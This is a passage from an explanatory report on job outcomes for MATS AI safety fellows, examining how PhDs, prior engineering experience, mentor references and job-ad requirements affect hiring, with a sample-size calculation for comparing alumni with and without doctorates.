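Most of the group had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join one and did. The one person who did join a lab was not working on safety. In an earlier survey of 16 of these fellows, at least 60% worried about meeting the requirements for technical jobs, including the three to five years of engineering experience that top labs asked for. A fellowship lasting a few months can't give an undergraduate the experience that a former software engineer already has.

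MATS blames the unemployment partly on people having few backup plans and partly on gaps in technical skill and research experience. It doesn't say what degrees or earlier jobs the three people had. Visas also limited some fellows' options, so where people end up can depend on citizenship as well as education.

Doctoral students may end up in academia because they had already started a PhD before the fellowship. Two people got their first choice by starting or continuing a PhD. Someone who returns to a paused PhD will be counted as an academic regardless of how the fellowship affected them, so a table of jobs by degree would have to separate returning students from alumni who chose academia after the fellowship.

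Anthropic's figures show that by 2026 the labs were hiring more fellows, at least through their own programs. The job outcomes of a cohort that looked for work in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to current prospects.

### How background could matter again at hiring

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that people who come to MATS with research experience "do so much better on average" than people with less, but he gave no figures. He was explaining why many people retrain for AI safety and still can't get hired, and he suggested that many should stay in academia and finish a PhD. The reviewers' scores for research independence, publications and other qualities explained less than a fifth of the differences in mentor ratings. This suggests a smaller advantage among fellows than "so much better" implies, though mentor ratings and jobs are different outcomes.

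Kidd attributes this to a shortage of managers. Teams at AI companies grow quickly, and one manager he knew of had 18 direct reports. These employers want people who need little supervision and can soon lead others. He added that young people have a good chance of standing out for their experience with the newest AI tools, since they have often spent more time using them.

MATS heard much the same when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. According to MATS, organisations have too few senior researchers to train juniors, so they hire only people who can work almost independently. The strongest evidence for a candidate is having worked with someone the employer trusts, which counts for more than credentials, interviews and even publications. Employers give little weight to a professor's general praise because they assume that all professors praise their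 students.

This should help fellows with modest backgrounds. After three months with a known researcher, an engineer from an obscure company can have the same reference as someone from Stanford. But the reference has to be good, and some employers told MATS that three months is often too short to show whether someone can do good research without close supervision. If the mentor can't tell, years of earlier research could provide the evidence.

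Some jobs also require experience that a fellowship doesn't provide. Frontier labs separate safety research from building safety measures into their products. The product jobs require senior software engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to acquire, and the labs fill many of them with their own engineers. In governance, employers most often found that candidates lacked direct experience of government, so a former civil servant would have an advantage there over a better-known academic.

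AI may strengthen the preference for experience. Interviewees said that senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. These are impressions from a small number of people, and fewer interviews covered governance than technical work. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion that fellowships are an important way to find staff.

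Job advertisements also favour experienced applicants. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026), which names no author, covers 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June. Only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Eleven advertisements gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. Organisations also hire through personal contacts without advertising, and the count doesn't show how many inexperienced fellows find work that way.

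### How many alumni would a comparison need?

Suppose 80% of alumni without PhDs work in AI safety and 90% of those with PhDs do. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 ≈ 196

MATS would therefore need to know what happened to about 200 people with PhDs and 200 without. When Kidd said that about 15% of fellows had PhDs, MATS had 446 past and present fellows, so about 67 had PhDs. By spring 2026 MATS counted 527 alumni, and the same percentage would give about 79.

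The other group is much larger than 200, which slightly raises the chance of detecting a gap. With 67 PhD holders and 379 others, the chance of detecting a ten-point gap is between a half and two thirds, depending on the test. It would drop below a half if only half of each group replied to a survey. Counting doctoral students with the PhD holders would raise it to about three in four, because the smaller group would grow to about 125 people if the 28% share from winter 2023–24 still holds.

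Detecting a gap as large as 70% versus 90% takes only about 60 people in each group, so MATS probably has enough alumni to do it, provided it knows where nearly all of them work. In 2024 MATS said it was tracing every alumnus's employer, mostly from public information, because the survey was incomplete. Even full records would cover only people MATS had selected, so a doctorate could matter more among applicants in general than it appears to among alumni.
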